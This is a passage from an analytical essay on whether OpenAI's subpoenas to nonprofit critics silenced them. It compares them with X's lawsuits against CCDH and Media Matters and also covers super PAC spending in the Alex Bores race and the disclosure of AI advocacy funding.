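Some recipients worried more about their reputations. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that advocates thought the subpoenas could damage their credibility by suggesting they had links to Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on an advisory commission that OpenAI set up, called the subpoenas "distressing". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation complained to Field that the press was now writing about subpoenas instead of the restructuring. Her foundation could pay lawyers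 more easily than Midas could, but it had the same difficulty drawing attention back to the charity's assets.

### The search for evidence of silence

None of the seven nonprofits is known to have withdrawn its criticism of OpenAI. Eyes on OpenAI, the coalition behind the April 2025 petition, grew from more than 50 organisations to more than 60 by January 2026 and was planning to step up its campaign. Johnston kept investigating the AI industry. Obsolete reports that in 2026 he caught Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack critics.

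In mid-2026, both Midas and its co-publisher, the Tech Oversight Project, which had not reported a subpoena, were attacking OpenAI or its political allies. If the subpoena had silenced Midas, it would probably have become quieter than its partner. The comparison is rough, because it covers only two groups and Johnston is unusually stubborn, but it is evidence against a large effect on the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed.

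An effect on other people would be much harder to see. A former employee who decides not to write to Midas leaves no record, and a foundation can reject a group's application because of its legal trouble but give another reason. But groups that carry on have a reason to talk about the pressure on them, since doing so brings sympathy and donations.

The best direct evidence of fear is still that some nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously. Better evidence might come from comparing how many former employees contacted Midas before and after October 2025, or from asking foundations whether they now avoid critics of AI companies. Nobody has published either kind of data.

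Money can make critics cautious too. In December 2025 the OpenAI Foundation announced $40.5 million in grants to more than 200 nonprofits, an average of about $200,000, which is well over twice Midas's income for 2024. One recipient, the community organising network PICO California, belonged to the Eyes on OpenAI coalition. It got $450,000 with no limits on its advocacy beyond the ordinary rules for charities, and said it would stay in the coalition. This is encouraging, but if a less secure group softened its criticism in 2026, an outsider could not tell whether it feared OpenAI's lawyers or hoped for a grant.

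### X's lawsuits against its critics

Grimmelmann compared the subpoenas to lawsuits that X, Musk's social media company, filed against nonprofits. Those cases have gone on long enough to give some idea of what litigation can do to a critic.

In July 2023, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American group that studies online hate speech and disinformation, over how it had collected its data. The month before, CCDH had reported that X failed to act on 99% of hateful posts by paying subscribers. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in March 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he found X cared far more about what CCDH had said than about its methods, and that X wanted damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. X appealed the following month.

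The case against Media Matters, a left-leaning American watchdog, has lasted much longer. In November 2023 the group published an analysis showing big companies' ads on X beside antisemitic posts, and several advertisers left. X sued in Texas within days, accusing Media Matters of manufacturing the pairings to drive advertisers away. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, called the suit a classic SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation"), in which the plaintiff uses the expense of a court case to punish a critic.

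In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's case against Media Matters (Hetzner, 2024, *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock rules Elon Musk can take media watchdog to trial*). X was also suing in Ireland and Singapore. A California judge blocked the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the block because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). In April 2026, more than two years after X sued, a Texas judge ordered the group to hand over lists of its employees and information about how it edits its work (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). Singapore's High Court put the case there on hold that June.

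By July 2025, The New York Times reported, Media Matters was struggling to pay its lawyers and had cut staff, scaled back its criticism and considered closing. This is much stronger evidence of a critic falling silent than anything that has emerged about OpenAI's subpoenas. X's lawsuits were only part of the cause, because Media Matters also had to pay to respond to investigations by the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri.

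X's lawsuit against advertisers had an even clearer effect, since X got rid of the initiative it was attacking despite losing in court. In August 2024 it accused the World Federation of Advertisers and others of organising an illegal boycott through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM). GARM, whose founders included Unilever and Procter & Gamble, aimed to keep brands away from harmful content. The federation announced days later that it would close GARM. A federal judge threw out X's case in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*. But Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* reported that when the two sides settled that July, the federation promised never to revive GARM or start anything similar.

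Grimmelmann's comparison is fair as a description of how such pressure works. In each dispute, a rich company could burden a critic long before a judge decided whether the company had a good case. But the burden on Media Matters was much heavier. X demanded damages, pursued Media Matters in three countries and eventually got an order for internal records. OpenAI asked Encode for documents, received objections and, as far as anyone knows, took no further action. Unlike Encode, Media Matters faced a possible judgment that could bankrupt it, and it could not end its case by writing a letter.

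### Where OpenAI's money did not help

Encode won most of what it fought over in the autumn of 2025. SB 53 became law, OpenAI never got the documents, and most public comment on the subpoenas was hostile to the company. These successes do not prove that the two sides were evenly matched. Encode kept its documents because discovery law supported its position and someone paid lawyers to argue it. It won the public argument partly because a deputy came to the door during dinner, which made a good story. A subpoena that arrived by email and asked only about donors might have attracted no attention.

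OpenAI also had to answer to its own staff, whom it could not easily replace. Joshua Achiam's public objection in October 2025 did more damage than another press release from Encode would have, because he was a loyal insider. He stayed on as the company's chief futurist but had left by September 2026, according to Obsolete. Nothing indicates that he left because of his criticism.

Staff seem to have influenced OpenAI again in 2026, over its links to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The network launched in August 2025, the month Calvin received his subpoena, and planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI and opposing those who wanted tougher rules. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen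 Horowitz, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Brockman and his wife each gave $12.5 million that year, Gizmodo found in federal election records.

One OpenAI employee told Transformer that staff had confronted Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, about the network at a tense meeting in May 2026 (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the network on 1 June. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead a rival network, claimed that his side's spending had caused the change. The staff meeting is at least as good an explanation, since it came shortly before OpenAI's statement, and both may have mattered.

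Obsolete offers a more cynical reading. Good AI researchers are scarce and can leave, so executives have reason to keep unpopular political work far enough away that employees won't feel responsible for it. If that is right, pressure from staff has more effect on how a company fights its critics than on whether it fights them.

### The Bores race

Advocates of AI regulation also have wealthy backers. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future promised to stop him and spent about $8 million trying. Groups that favour tough AI rules spent more than $18 million to support him, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. About $12 million of that came from Public First Action, Carson's network,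 which has ties to Anthropic. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) later put the totals at about $8.2 million against Bores and more than $19 million for him.

In June 2026, Bores narrowly lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another assembly member. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, thought one could argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

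Calvin told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it looking much less imposing. Carson called the loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, dismissed this as spin after a failure.

Kovacevich is right about the result. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one and he still lost, so it is hard to call the race a triumph of organised money for either side. Calvin's point, which was about other politicians, also has some support. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI safety bill would care more about that than who won one seat in Manhattan.

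The race was closer to a contest within a rich industry than to one between that industry and poor idealists. OpenAI's own staff funded both sides. While Brockman funded Leading the Future, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer at the company, gave $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores, according to federal records that Transformer compiled and the Center for Political Accountability cited.

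But Encode did not have $18 million itself. Rich allies can help a small group by rewarding politicians who support its bills, but the group can't use their money to answer a subpoena or buy insurance for a report. Its allies' goals may also differ from its own, since a network with ties to Anthropic could back safety rules because its donors believe in them and still prefer rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its competitors can.

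### The right to ask who pays

The spending on Bores makes OpenAI's question about its critics' funding look more reasonable than it did in 2025. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary had wanted to know whether the critics' backers held stakes in competitors. By mid-2026 a network with ties to a competitor was spending millions to support AI regulation, and voters had good reason to want to know that. This doesn't justify the earlier subpoenas, because OpenAI did not subpoena Public First Action, and the group's spending on Bores came later.

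OpenAI has faced the same question. In its 1 June statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It said that Brockman's support for Leading the Future was personal and that the company did not direct the network or see inside its operations. It also called on advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a spontaneous public movement.

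Transformer found reasons to doubt parts of this account. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the network's advocacy group, had written in a text message a month earlier that he had four funders and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI. OpenAI said Lehane advised the network when it was starting but was no longer involved, and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

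Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If so, both sides' statements about money were accurate. According to Leamer, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' money could have reached his group indirectly. OpenAI had made a similar argument about Musk when it asked Encode about indirect donations. The Tech Oversight Project called OpenAI's denials "outright lies", which goes further than the evidence. But Brockman is the company's president, and he and his wife supplied about a third of the $75 million the network had raised. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants.

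Anyone, including a rich company, may ask who funds an advocacy group, and the public may draw conclusions from a refusal to answer. In 2025 OpenAI could also demand an answer under threat of a court order, because it was already in a lawsuit. Encode and Midas had no such power over Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had to investigate in public, and they connected the group to anonymous accounts on X. The group then blamed the accounts on an outside contractor. If only litigants can force an advocacy group to disclose its finances, the public will mostly learn about the groups that rich companies choose to pursue.

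A disclosure law that covered every group lobbying on AI would be fairer. It could require them to name large donors with a financial interest in an AI company, which would have answered O'Leary's question and also revealed who funds Build American AI. If Encode named such donors voluntarily, accusations about hidden backers would be harder to sustain. But many people who know and care about AI safety work for AI companies or hold shares in them. An OpenAI employee who made a large donation to Encode would have to be named, and might reasonably not want Lehane to know about it.
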